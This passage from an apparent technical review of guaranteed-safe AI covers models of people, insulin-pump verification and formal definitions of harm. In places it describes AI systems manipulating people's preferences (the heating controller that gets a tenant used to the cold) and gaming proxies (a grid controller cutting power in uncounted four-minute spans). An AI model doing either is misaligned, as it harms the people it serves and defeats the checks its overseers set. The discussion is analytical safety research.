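Kumar and Garrabrant also describe difficulties with their proposal. Much of what people want from AI concerns people, so a system without a model of them may not be very useful. The system may also learn about people indirectly, since data that people produce or select contain information about their behaviour. For example, if an engineer deletes the variable for "the owner's fears", the system can still predict those fears from charging records.

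Bajcsy and Fisac want developers to use richer, more context-aware models of people. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot tells her to put a bowl in the microwave, and she picks a metal one. A safe answer would have specified a microwave-safe bowl, but the chatbot would have needed to foresee her mistake. They define safety as continuing to meet a person's critical needs, and they want it to hold for any conceivable human behaviour, including suitably pessimistic cases.

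A coarse model can handle the bowl example without representing why she would choose metal. If the list of behaviours includes "she uses any bowl in the kitchen", the first answer fails and the corrected one passes, provided that she follows it. The case for detailed models is stronger when there are too many possible responses to list, as in most conversations, or when the worst response on the list would rule out every answer. For chargers and crossings, a sensible compromise is to use detailed models to search for behaviours missing from the list, but to base the proof only on the list. Predicting how to persuade someone then gives the planner no advantage in the proof.

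### When the system changes what people want

A plan can also change the preferences by which people judge it. Perdomo and colleagues mention recommendations that shape people's preferences and therefore what they consume. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies decision problems in which a person's reward function is part of the state and the AI system's actions can alter it. The paper shows that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing people in ways they would not want.

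Suppose a heating controller keeps a flat at 18°C for ten weeks to save power. The tenant would like 21°C at first, but she gets used to the cold, and the temperature she wants falls by 0.3°C each week until it reaches 18°C. Counting discomfort as degrees below what she wants, summed over the weeks, gives three different results:

| Preferences that count | Total discomfort |
|---|---|
| Those she had at the start | 30 degree-weeks |
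| Those she has each week | 16.5 degree-weeks |
| Those she has at the end | 0 |

The flat is equally cold in all three rows. If the specification uses her final preferences, the controller scores best by getting her used to the cold. Using her initial preferences removes that incentive, but it also penalizes the controller for any change she would welcome, such as discovering that she sleeps better in a cooler room. Using her weekly preferences is a compromise, but it still rewards the controller for quickly lowering the temperature she prefers.

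Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should optimise when preferences can change. Each definition either allowed influence that people would object to or made the system too averse to risk. They conclude there may be no straightforward solution. A verifier can check any of the eight once somebody has chosen it, but that choice determines whether ten weeks at 18°C count as harm.

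## Patients, whose bodies and choices are both modelled

An insulin pump acts on the patient's body, whereas a heating controller affects its tenant through the air around her. The pump's world model therefore has to describe how the patient's body responds as well as what she does. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. In automated insulin delivery, also known as an artificial pancreas, a sensor estimates glucose every few minutes, a program calculates a dose and a pump delivers it under the skin.

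The usual target range for blood glucose is 70–180 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre). Below 70, a patient can have a seizure, fall into a coma or die. High glucose mostly damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart over years, although levels above 300 can cause an emergency called ketoacidosis. The pump can't remove insulin once it has delivered it. In Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues' *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*, a dose starts to work after 20 minutes, peaks at around 90 minutes and lasts for four to six hours.

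The patient is the process being controlled, the person the specification protects and the main source of disturbance. She eats, exercises and sleeps on the sensor. In many systems she also gives herself a bolus, an extra dose of insulin for a meal, which *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) describes as a manual addition to the control algorithm.

### A body in three equations

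The simplest widely used model of glucose is Richard Bergman's minimal model. Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, write it as

$$\dot G = -S_G G - X(G+G_b) + D, \qquad \dot X = -P_2 X + P_3 I, \qquad \dot I = -n(I+I_b) + \frac{u}{V}.$$

- $G$ is how far blood glucose is above the patient's resting level $G_b$.
- $X$ is insulin action, the rate at which extra insulin is removing glucose at the moment.
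- $I$ is how far insulin in the blood is above its resting level $I_b$.
- $D$ is the rate at which a meal adds glucose, $u$ is the pump's rate and $V$ is the volume in which the insulin spreads.
- $S_G$ sets how fast glucose returns to its resting level without extra insulin. $P_2$ sets how fast insulin action fades, $P_3$ how strongly insulin in the blood builds it up, and $n$ how fast the body clears insulin.

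$S_G$ averages 0.028 per minute and $P_2$ averages 0.025 per minute. Suppose a patient with a resting glucose level of 80 mg/dL is at 90, with an insulin action of 0.02 per minute left over from dinner. The pump has already returned to its background rate, and the insulin in her blood is at its resting level. Her glucose still falls to about 64 over the next 40 minutes because insulin action takes 28 minutes to halve, so a controller that waits for a low reading acts too late to prevent the fall.

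The real delay is longer than in these equations, which put insulin straight into the blood. The Dalla Man model has ten variables, including two for insulin under the skin, but a larger model is harder to fit to a person. Kushner, Bortz and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Artificial Pancreas Verification and Synthesis*, point out that the version in the UVA/Padova simulator has nearly 40 patient parameters, and that records of glucose and insulin do not determine them uniquely.

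### From one body to a set of possible patients

Singh and colleagues give each of $S_G$, $P_2$, $P_3$ and $n$ a range, and let $D$ vary in any way between zero and a maximum. Each combination represents a possible patient on a possible day. They prove that, under certain conditions, their controller keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for all of these patients without receiving any information about meals.

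The proof checks which way glucose moves at the edges of the safe range. At 70 mg/dL, a patient with a resting level of 80 is 10 below it, so her body raises glucose by $0.028 \times 10 = 0.28$ mg/dL a minute. Leftover insulin lowers it by $70X$ mg/dL a minute. Glucose can't fall below 70 if $X$ is below $0.28/70 = 0.004$ per minute, and the controller has to guarantee this for the worst values in the parameter ranges.

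The model does not allow $D$ to be negative, so it cannot represent exercise that lowers glucose. If running lowers glucose by 0.3 mg/dL a minute, glucose falls below 70 mg/dL even when there is no insulin action left to switch off.

The conditions also limit how fast the controller may change its target for insulin action. With the average parameters, the target must change by less than $0.025 \times 0.004 = 0.0001$ per minute each minute. *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) uses a digestion curve on which a 70 g meal adds about 4 mg/dL a minute at its peak. For a maximum $D$ of that size, the target must be able to reach 0.022, which would take more than three and a half hours. Without extra insulin, a steady input at the meal's peak rate pushes glucose from 125, where the controller starts to respond, to 180 in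 half an hour. The conditions therefore seem impossible to meet together for such a meal. A finer proof might limit only decreases in the target, since only those depend on insulin wearing off, but as it stands the theorem does not explain the controller's good results in simulation.

Those results hold as long as the simulated body obeys the same three equations. In 300 three-day runs with varied physiology and meals, glucose never left the range. Singh and colleagues then moved the controller to a 13-variable simulator. In six virtual patients who ate three meals, glucose was above 180 for 6.6% of the time, or about 95 minutes a day, though never below 70. The larger model contains behaviour that the smaller one leaves out, so the guarantee does not carry over to it, let alone to a person.

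The choice of ranges matters too. One comparison controller never let the average patient's glucose fall below 70, but in a patient whose $P_3$ was three times as high, glucose was below 70 for 35% of the time.

### A proof for one virtual patient's night

Chen and colleagues started from the more detailed Dalla Man model and proved a narrower result, for a controller that switches between five preset insulin rates as the sensor reading passes certain thresholds. The proof assumes that the patient starts with a glucose level of 120–160 mg/dL, eats 50–90 g of carbohydrate and then nothing for 12 hours, and that each sensor reading is off by at most 10 mg/dL.

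The verifier computes the reachable set as it does for a pedestrian, but the variables are quantities such as blood glucose and insulin under the skin. It advances the set five minutes at a time. If the set spans a threshold, the verifier follows both insulin rates. If every glucose value in every set is at least 70, the specification "glucose never below 70 mg/dL" holds for all the starting levels, meals and sensor errors.

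With one choice of rates, the verifier proved that glucose stayed above 70 but could not rule out levels above 300. With another, it proved that glucose stayed within both limits. Neither choice guaranteed a level of 70–180 during the last two hours of the night. Each run took less than six minutes.

The proof covers many dinners but only one modelled patient, because it uses a single published set of physiological parameters. It includes no boluses or exercise. It also replaces the model's digestion equations with a simpler curve, which can differ from them by nearly 30% of its peak. Chen and colleagues defend this by noting, correctly, that the original equations only approximate laboratory data. But they could have added the error to the curve as an interval, an option they mention, and the proof would then have covered the original equations as well.

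### Searching for the worst night

A search for failures can handle more realistic software than a proof can. Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues, in *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas*, tested an overnight controller that bases the dose on how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing. Engineers call this PID control. For each simulated night, their program calculates how close the patient came to breaking the specification. For "never below 70 between minutes 100 and 700", that is

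$$\rho = \min_{100 \le t \le 700} \big(G(t) - 70\big).$$

An optimiser then varies dinner, a snack, the boluses and about 120 sensor errors to make $\rho$ as small as possible, and a negative value means a violation.

The search found violations of three of the six specifications. It found a night on which glucose reached 472 mg/dL, nights with more than three hours above 240, and cases where the controller gave insulin while glucose was below 90. It found no level below 70. The lowest was about 75, but glucose could have been lower on nights the program did not try.

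The ranges explain part of this result. Dinner could contain up to 150 g of carbohydrate, but the patient took at most 0.01 units of insulin per gram, or 1.5 units for the largest dinner. The follow-up study by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues allowed 0.05–0.2 units per gram, which is 7.5–30 units for the same meal. Unless the first range is a misprint, the search hardly tested an overdose at dinner, one of the most obvious causes of low glucose.

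The follow-up tested the actual software of a different controller, which was then in clinical trials, and found violations of eight of ten specifications. In one case, sensor errors made the program's forecast wrong, and the program resumed insulin delivery while glucose was below 70. In another, the controller lowered a patient's glucose below 70 on a night when it would have stayed above 80 without the controller. A clinical trial can hardly make that comparison, because each patient spends a given night either with the controller or without it.

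Sensor errors were the main cause of the violations, and the search allowed any error up to 20 mg/dL at each reading. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues want to use more realistic error patterns and estimate how likely each failure is. In a trial of an earlier version of the controller, 45 patients spent more time in the target range. This is compatible with the violations found by the search, because a trial of that size mostly covers ordinary nights, while the search looks for the worst one.

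### Putting odds on meals

The modeller needs probabilities for what the patient eats to estimate how often a bad night happens. In *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2017), Shmarov, Paoletti and colleagues treat meals as random and search for the controller settings with the lowest probability of leaving the safe range. Their solver returns an interval that provably contains this probability. If every interval is at most $\varepsilon$ wide, the chosen controller's risk is within $1.5\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. They also find the largest disturbance a given controller can handle at an accepted level of risk.

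Such a probability depends on what counts as safe. *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) uses a range of 4–16 mmol/L, or about 72–288 mg/dL, to allow for high glucose after meals. A patient could spend all day at 250 mg/dL without leaving this range. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) lets a specification refer to the percentage of time below 70 mg/dL or above 180 mg/dL, which is closer to how doctors judge glucose control.

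A patient's risk also depends on which meals she is likely to eat. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) classified 54.44% of possible two-meal days as unsafe, close to the 52.47% in the reference data. This is a share of all the combinations of meal times and sizes that the test allowed, so a patient who rarely eats 100 g at midnight could have a much lower risk. *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) models the eating habits and physiology of individual patients, and uses sampling methods that concentrate on rare failures.

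### Models fitted to real patients

Kushner and colleagues avoided detailed physiology altogether. They had overnight records from a home trial with 50 patients, 40 nights each, and fitted simple formulas that predict a range of future glucose levels. One formula for one patient's first night was

$$G(t+60) \in 0.58\,G(t-60) + 0.62\,G(t) - 16.08\,I(t-60) + [-28.22,\ 27.76],$$

where $G$ is now the glucose level itself, $I$ is active insulin in units and time is in minutes. If her glucose is 120 and was also 120 an hour ago, when she had one unit of active insulin, the formula predicts 100–156 mg/dL an hour from now.

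They combined several such formulas, with different delays, and kept only the values that all of them allowed. If each formula's range is right 99% of the time, five are right together at least 95% of the time. The real readings fell inside the combined range about 95% of the time. The 95% minimum relies on the errors they observed, because the general inequality they cite guarantees only 94% for each formula and therefore 69% for five.

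They then computed worst cases for a published academic controller related to the one in Medtronic's 670G, the first commercial system to automate part of insulin delivery in this way. Under the controller's standard tuning rule, they could rule out high glucose for 38 of 44 patients, but low glucose for only two. A new rule, based on daily insulin needs and HbA1c (a blood test that reflects average glucose over months), brought 82% of the patients within bounds.

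The controller had been through extensive clinical trials, so the standard rule is unlikely to endanger 42 of 44 real patients. Kushner and colleagues suggest that commercial devices have safety features that their model lacks, such as a shut-off when the device predicts low glucose. But the analysis did reproduce a clinical finding that the controller worked less well for patients whose HbA1c was already near 6%. The analysis is therefore probably more reliable for ranking patients by risk than for estimating how large the risk is.

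The researchers left out the nights that matter most, those on which a patient needed sugar to treat low glucose, so the formulas rest on nights that went fairly well. They excluded these nights because nobody had recorded how much sugar the patient took. The researchers also had no data on meals or exercise. In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan later replaced the linear formulas with neural networks that also predict ranges, but a more flexible model cannot recover information missing from the records.

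### What the US regulator accepted

Chen and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted the UVA/Padova simulator, which uses the Dalla Man model, as a replacement for animal trials of these controllers. The simulator includes virtual adults, adolescents and children, each defined by a set of parameters. A developer can run a new algorithm on all of them before testing it on people.

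This acceptance covers the step before human trials. It does not mean that a virtual patient predicts what will happen to a particular person, whose parameters nobody can determine from glucose and insulin records alone. Simulated trials also usually give every virtual patient the same fixed schedule of meals and boluses, so the patients differ in their bodies but not in their behaviour. The version of the model in the studies by Cameron, Sankaranarayanan and Chen lacked exercise and the hormones that raise glucose when it falls too low, both of which a later version added. Without those hormones, the model is least reliable around low glucose, the main danger the specification addresses.

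Simulated patients also tend to look healthier than real ones. In *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022), two controllers kept simulated patients' blood glucose in the safe range 93.49% and 79.46% of the time. In the clinical trial whose patients the testbed reproduced, the figure was 66.18%. Real patients spent about eight hours a day outside the range, compared with an hour and a half under the better simulated controller. The controllers differed as well, so the simulator may not account for the whole gap. But the gap is a reason not to treat the 93.4% that Singh and colleagues report for unannounced meals as a forecast for real patients. The clinical target is 70%, and they still describe fully autonomous control in everyday life as a challenge.

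### When the patient forgets

Many proofs assume that the patient follows certain rules, such as announcing meals, taking boluses or eating nothing after dinner. Suppose she has three meals a day and forgets to announce one in ten, independently of the others. A proof that assumes she announces every meal then covers only $0.9^{21}$, or about 11%, of her weeks.

The alternative is to model the lapse. Cameron and colleagues let the bolus be zero and its timing vary by 15 minutes, which covers a patient who forgets it or takes it late. In the follow-up study, too small a bolus led to hours of high glucose, and the controller did not add enough insulin to compensate.

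The opposite mistake is more urgent. If the patient whose formula appears above takes four units of insulin for a dinner she then doesn't eat, her glucose two hours later is about 64 mg/dL lower, other readings being equal, which is enough to take her from 130 to 66. A model in which every bolus comes with a meal does not include this case.

Patients also change the device itself. O'Kelly and colleagues note that many replace their pump's algorithm with unregulated open-source software because they are unhappy with the results. A proof about the original algorithm no longer applies to these patients. They reportedly do better than patients on standard care, but serious failures are too rare for anecdotes to show how safe the software is.

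### Treatments with less feedback

The same method can be used to plan a course of tablets, with ranges for how the patient's body processes the drug and a list of ways she might take it. Suppose half of the drug in her body remains after a day, each tablet adds one unit, and the drug works if at least 0.3 units remain just before each dose. If she takes every tablet, that level settles at 1. One missed tablet then lowers it to 0.5, and two in a row lower it to 0.25, which is too little. If she misses every other tablet, it never drops below one third. The treatment works for any pattern without two consecutive misses, so the doctor doesn't have to assume that she never forgets.

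That weaker assumption can still fail. If she has an independent 10% chance of forgetting each tablet, she has about a 75% chance of getting through 30 days without missing two in a row, but only a 3.5% chance of getting through a year. The assumption also depends on her physiology. If only 40% of the drug remains after a day, a single missed tablet lowers the level to 0.27, so a model covering a range of bodies that includes hers must assume that no patient ever misses a tablet.

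The less often a patient is measured, the more a safety proof depends on the model of her behaviour. An insulin controller gets a new reading every few minutes, so it can correct for many wrong assumptions before they do harm. But a doctor may not learn that a patient has stopped taking her tablets until the next appointment, weeks later.

For triage, where a system decides which patients are seen first, the model would have to include how quickly each illness gets worse and which patients give up and go home. Triage involves a much wider range of conditions than glucose control does, and patients who learn that reporting pain moves them up the queue may change what they report.

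Simulated patients could help researchers design a clinical trial, but adherence affects the result here too. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a stroke from 10% to 6% in people who take it. If 30% of the participants given the drug stop taking it immediately, and their risk is otherwise average, the treated group's risk is 7.2%. The difference between the groups shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.8, and the trial needs about twice as many people to detect it. If researchers simulated only patients who take every dose, they would plan a trial that is too small.

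## Writing harm and wellbeing into the safety specification

The specification for an insulin pump is fairly easy to write, because doctors know what happens to a patient whose glucose falls below 70 mg/dL. Harms such as bruises, cold flats and lost years of life are harder to express as a number. A verifier can only check a formula over the variables in the world model, so somebody has to choose a quantity to represent each harm and decide how much of it is acceptable.

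### What common proxies measure

Such a quantity is called a proxy. For a robot that works beside people, a common proxy is contact force. An engineer can treat the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring with stiffness $k$. The impact has energy $\tfrac12\mu v^2$, and a spring compressed with a peak force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within a limit:

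$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_{\text{robot}}} + \frac{1}{m_{\text{body}}}.$$

Suppose the force limit is 150 N and the moving part of the robot weighs 10 kg. For a hand that weighs 0.6 kg and has a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, the robot may move at up to 0.73 m/s. For a chest with 40 kg behind it and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, it may move at up to 0.34 m/s. A verifier can check these limits from the robot's speed and the parts of the body within its reach. But the formula ignores how sharp the tool is and whether the person is standing on a ladder, where a push too gentle to leave a bruise can cause a fatal fall.

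An injury risk curve converts a physical measurement, such as impact speed, into the probability of an injury of a given severity. Researchers often fit a curve of the form

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(x - x_0)}}$$

to accident data, where $x_0$ is the value at which half of the people suffer that injury. With $x_0 = 50$ km/h and $b = 0.1$, a pedestrian hit at 30 km/h has a 12% chance of serious injury. In the crossing example, where the car hits a crossing pedestrian with probability 0.02, her risk of serious injury is therefore 0.0024. The curve describes the average person in the data. If $x_0$ is 15 km/h lower for an elderly pedestrian, her chance of serious injury at 30 km/h is 38%, about three times as high. A curve for serious injuries also leaves out the broken wrist that ends a violinist's career.

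For a power grid, the specification can limit the expected hours without electricity per household. Engineers can calculate this from the probability and length of each outage and the number of homes it affects. But in this measure, twelve one-hour outages in June count the same as one twelve-hour outage on a freezing night, and a household with a ventilator counts the same as one with a gas fire.

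Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) cover more of what people care about. They multiply each year of life by a weight, usually between 0 for death and 1 for full health, so ten years at 0.5 count as five. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) mentions that health economists often use QALYs as a measure of utility. They make it possible to compare a drug that prolongs life with one that relieves pain. However, the weights usually come from surveys, and many respondents have never had the condition they are asked to value. The multiplication also has the uncomfortable consequence that ten more years for someone whose weight is 0.5 count half as much as they would for someone in full health. Losses unrelated to health, such as losing a home, don't count.

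A planner can also exploit a proxy's gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the grid specification counts only outages longer than five minutes. A controller that searches hard enough may find that it can switch a street off for four minutes at a time, all night, without any of the outages being counted. No human operator would think to run a grid this way, so the rule may have worked well for decades. The proxy therefore has to be more accurate when the planner is better at searching.

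### A formula for causing harm

A limit on a proxy applies regardless of what caused the damage. A patient may end up disabled because of a bad treatment or because her illness was too advanced for any treatment to help. To forbid the AI system from *harming* her, the specification needs a definition of causing harm. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues include in an appendix the definition from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). Joseph Halpern co-wrote both papers.

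The definition uses a causal model, a set of variables with equations that determine how each depends on others. One variable is the outcome $o$ for the person, and a function $U$ gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1. The model also contains a default utility $d$, which represents how well off she could normally expect to be. An action $a$ that led to outcome $o$ harmed her if two conditions hold:

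- $U(o) < d$, so she is worse off than the default.
- There is an alternative action $a'$ such that doing $a$ rather than $a'$ caused $o$ rather than some better outcome $o'$, with $U(o) < U(o')$.

Suppose being cured has a utility of 1, being disabled 0.5 and being dead 0. Treatment A leaves a patient disabled, and treatment B would have cured her. The second condition holds because her utility is 0.5 and would have been 1 under treatment B. If the default utility is 0.8, her utility is below the default, so the first condition also holds and treatment A harmed her. If the default is 0.4, the first condition fails, and the same outcome counts only as a failure to benefit her.

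Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend this to an amount of harm. For a given alternative it is

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(d,\ U(o')) - U(o)\big),$$

and the harm done by the action is the largest such amount over all the alternatives. The minimum means that nobody is harmed by missing out on more than the default, or on more than the alternative could have achieved.

| Result of A | Result of B | Harm with default 0.8 | Harm with default 0.4 |
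|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Cured | 0.3 | 0 |
| Disabled | Disabled | 0 | 0 |
| Dead | Disabled | 0.5 | 0.4 |

These definitions concern one person in one known situation. To turn them into a specification, an engineer assigns probabilities to the situations the system may meet and requires, for example, that the probability of harm be at most 0.001.

The appendix treats an action as the cause of an outcome if the outcome would have been different under the alternative, and notes that the full definition is more complicated. This simple test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a controller mistakenly cuts a street's power at six o'clock, and a tree falls across the same line a minute later. The street would have been dark all evening anyway, so by the simple test the controller did no harm. Halpern's full definition lets us hold some facts as they actually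 were while considering the alternative. The tree did not interrupt the supply, because the line was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the controller's mistake, the lights stay on, so the controller caused the outage.

This extra accuracy makes the verifier's work harder. Beckers and colleagues show that deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general. They don't expect this to matter in practice because the causal models in a dispute over harm will have few variables. That is reasonable for a court examining one accident, but a world model of a city's grid has far more variables. Dalrymple and colleagues write that using the definition in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

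### Who sets the default

Beckers and colleagues deliberately do not say how to choose the default. In one example, a diner decides not to tip his waiter. In the United States, waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, so the default includes the tip and the diner harmed the waiter, whereas in much of Europe the default does not include it. They treat a dispute over a missed tumour the same way. An automated system overlooks an operable tumour that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. Her family compares this with what a human doctor would have done, while the hospital argues that using the system is the best policy overall and that only outcomes possible under that policy should count.

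They regard this flexibility as a strength, because it makes clear what the two sides disagree about. In court, people can argue about the default after the event, but a verifier needs the number beforehand, and it can decide the result. If the default is 0, no action ever counts as harm, because no outcome has a utility below 0. If it is 1, any imperfect outcome counts as harm if the action caused it and an alternative would have led to a better one. A developer whose product has to pass the check therefore shouldn't choose the default.

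Taking the default from ordinary practice can lower the standard for people who are already badly served. Suppose patients with a certain illness usually reach a utility of 0.8 at a well-funded hospital and 0.4 at a poor one. If each hospital uses its own average as the default, leaving a curable patient disabled counts as harm at the first hospital but not at the second. A single national default avoids this, although the poor hospital may then fail the check until it gets more money.

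### Comparing a treatment with what would have happened anyway

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default *action* instead of a default utility. Let $Y_a$ be what happens to a person under action $a$, and $Y_{\bar a}$ what would have happened to the same person under the default action $\bar a$, such as a placebo. The expected harm is

$$h(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ U(Y_{\bar a}) - U(Y_a)\big)\big].$$

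The expected benefit $b(a)$ is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility between the two actions.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, yet they say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. Treatment 1 kills nobody who would have survived without it, so its harm is 0. Half of the 20% killed by treatment 2 would have recovered on their own, so its harm is 0.1. The benefits are 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both.

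A system that maximises survival rates these treatments equally. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract $\lambda h$ from the utility, where $\lambda$ measures how much the decision-maker wants to avoid causing harm. With $\lambda = 1$, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so even a perfect randomised trial only gives bounds on this kind of harm, as Sawant and Stensrud stress. In a trial here, 80% of patients would survive with either treatment and 50% without. That is consistent with any harm between 0 and 0.2 for each treatment, so a cautious verifier would have to report 0.2 for both. To distinguish their harms, it needs a model of how each treatment works, for instance from doctors who can tell whether the drug or the disease killed a patient. The 2024 definition of a world model doesn't guarantee this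 information, because it only requires the possible distributions of outcomes for each action separately.

Beckers and colleagues agree that treatment 1 is less harmful, but they put the harm at 16% of patients for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2. The first figure matches the 20% who die under treatment 1, multiplied by the 80% chance that treatment 2 would have cured them. The second is everyone whom treatment 2 kills, including those who would otherwise have died of the disease. Beckers and colleagues object to comparing each treatment only with no treatment, when a better treatment may be available. They add that, under the formula, a default action can never count as harmful. If a doctor follows the guidelines and her patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction to the drug, most people would say that the drug harmed him. But if following the guidelines is the default action, the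 formula gives a harm of zero.

Sawant and Stensrud found another problem that arises when there are more than two options. In their hypothetical example, patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill.

- Without treatment, one sixth die within a year and the rest still have latent tuberculosis.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured but have side effects, and half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
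- With weak antibiotics, one sixth are cured without side effects, and the rest develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, which is less serious than the extensively resistant kind but worse than the latent infection.

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But between two thirds and five sixths of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. So a regulator who approves each new drug because it helps at least as many patients as it harms, compared with the last one, can end up with a drug that is worse for most patients than no treatment.

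This cycle arises because the baseline changes with each comparison and because the rule counts a small loss the same as a large one. If the baseline stays fixed, the score that Richens and colleagues propose gives each treatment a single number, so the treatments can be ranked without a cycle. A specification that will remain in use for years should therefore name one baseline and keep it, rather than replace it with the behavior of the last approved system.

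### When doing nothing is dangerous

Ammann's 2026 programme thesis for Safeguarded AI gives, as an example of a specification, a cap on how likely harm may be "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". This baseline works well for a system that people could leave switched off. If a household robot breaks someone's toe, that person would have been fine had the robot been off.

It works less well if inaction is harmful. Suppose that on a freezing evening an overloaded cable will fail unless a grid controller acts, and the failure would leave 300 of 1,000 homes without heating overnight. Plan A prevents the failure by switching off 100 homes, chosen without regard to which ones the cable supplies. Plan B prevents it by switching off 20. Here "relative to" has at least two possible meanings, and they give opposite results.

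If it means the difference in probability, a home's risk falls from 30% to 10% under plan A and to 2% under plan B. Both plans pass. A careless plan that cuts off 290 homes also passes, because 29% is still less than 30%.

If it means the share of homes that lose heating and would otherwise have kept it, as in Richens and colleagues' measure, plan A harms about 70 homes (7%) and plan B about 14 (1.4%). With a limit of 1%, the verifier rejects both plans. The controller then does nothing, and 300 homes lose heating.

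The definition by Beckers and colleagues works better because it takes into account every alternative in the model. If the default is a heated home, plan B harms at most 20 homes, plan A at most 100 and inaction at most 300. These figures rank the plans sensibly, although none is harmless. A specification for emergencies also needs a rule for when every plan exceeds the limit, such as choosing the one that exceeds it least.

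The list of alternatives can be disputed too. Beckers and colleagues describe an automated car that detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway. It will hit the stationary car in 8 seconds, and its designers assume that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over. Without alerting him, the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him much more severely, so the manufacturer can argue that the car's action was justified. Bob says that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. Whether the car left him worse off than necessary depends on whether "alert Bob" is on the list, and a baseline of doing nothing leaves that option out.

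"Doing nothing" may not have a clear meaning for a system that runs all the time. An insulin pump that does nothing might deliver no insulin, which could kill the patient, or continue at its background rate. For such systems, the backup controller is a better baseline because it would take over if the verifier rejected the plan.

### Risk to many people at once

When an accident can kill many people, regulators can limit how often accidents of each size may happen. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this kind of limit, called a societal risk curve, as something that society could require of AI developers. Let $F(N)$ be the expected number of accidents per year that kill $N$ or more people. A typical limit has the form

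$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{\alpha}} \quad \text{for every } N \ge 1.$$

Suppose one system kills one person every 100 years on average, and another kills 100 people every 10,000 years. Both average 0.01 deaths a year. With $C = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 1$, both are acceptable. With $\alpha = 2$, the limit for accidents with 100 deaths is 0.000002 a year, and the second system exceeds it by a factor of 50. The exponent therefore represents how much worse a society considers one large disaster than many separate deaths.

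The result also depends on what counts as one system. If ten towns each have a controller that just meets the limit, the country can have ten times the number of accidents permitted for one system. The curve also shows how many people die but not who they are.

An average has the same weakness. Suppose a specification allows an average of two hours a year without electricity. Under one plan for a town of 10,000 homes, 9,800 lose power for one hour and 200 at the end of an old line lose it for 51 hours. The plan passes because the average is two hours. Applying the limit to each district may not help. If the town has four districts of 2,500 homes, and each contains 50 of the badly affected homes, every district also averages two hours. A constraint for each group protects people only if the groups separate those at high risk from those at low risk. A limit of six hours for each home would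 reject the plan.

A limit on harm to each person can apply to her risk beforehand or her loss afterwards. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. In one, the victims all belong to an identifiable group, such as poor African Americans, and in the other they are chosen at random. Most people would judge the policies very differently, even though the total harm is equal. A rule that caps each person's risk at 2% permits the random policy, under which everyone faces a 1% risk, and forbids the other if its victims are known in advance. The rule does nothing to reduce the number of victims, so the specification also needs a limit on total harm.

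Beckers and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Heidari and colleagues to add up weighted probabilities, $w(p_1) + \dots + w(p_n)$, rather than raw ones. The weights reflect how people react to risk, which often means giving small probabilities extra weight. This can have an odd result. Suppose one policy harms a particular person for certain, and another gives each of 1,000 people a 0.1% risk of the same harm. If the weighting doubles small probabilities and leaves certainty at 1, the first policy scores 1 and the second scores 2, so the rule selects the first and sacrifices the known victim. If the weighting treats small probabilities as zero, as people sometimes do, the second policy scores 0 and is selected instead. So describing how people react to risk does not settle how a specification should treat it.

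### Choosing acceptable risks with the people affected

In the 2024 definition of guaranteed-safe AI, the specification encodes society's risk criteria, which Dalrymple and colleagues say collective deliberation should ideally determine. Safeguarded AI has a separate strand of work on this. Ammann wants processes in which diverse groups of stakeholders deliberate over acceptable risks and specifications, and quantitative bargaining solutions that combine their preferences, even when information about them is incomplete. Another strand is meant to build tools that help people express what they know or want and show them edge cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification. If the work succeeds, specifications should come close to what the affected public "would endorse on reflection". These are research aims, so it is too early to judge how well the methods work.

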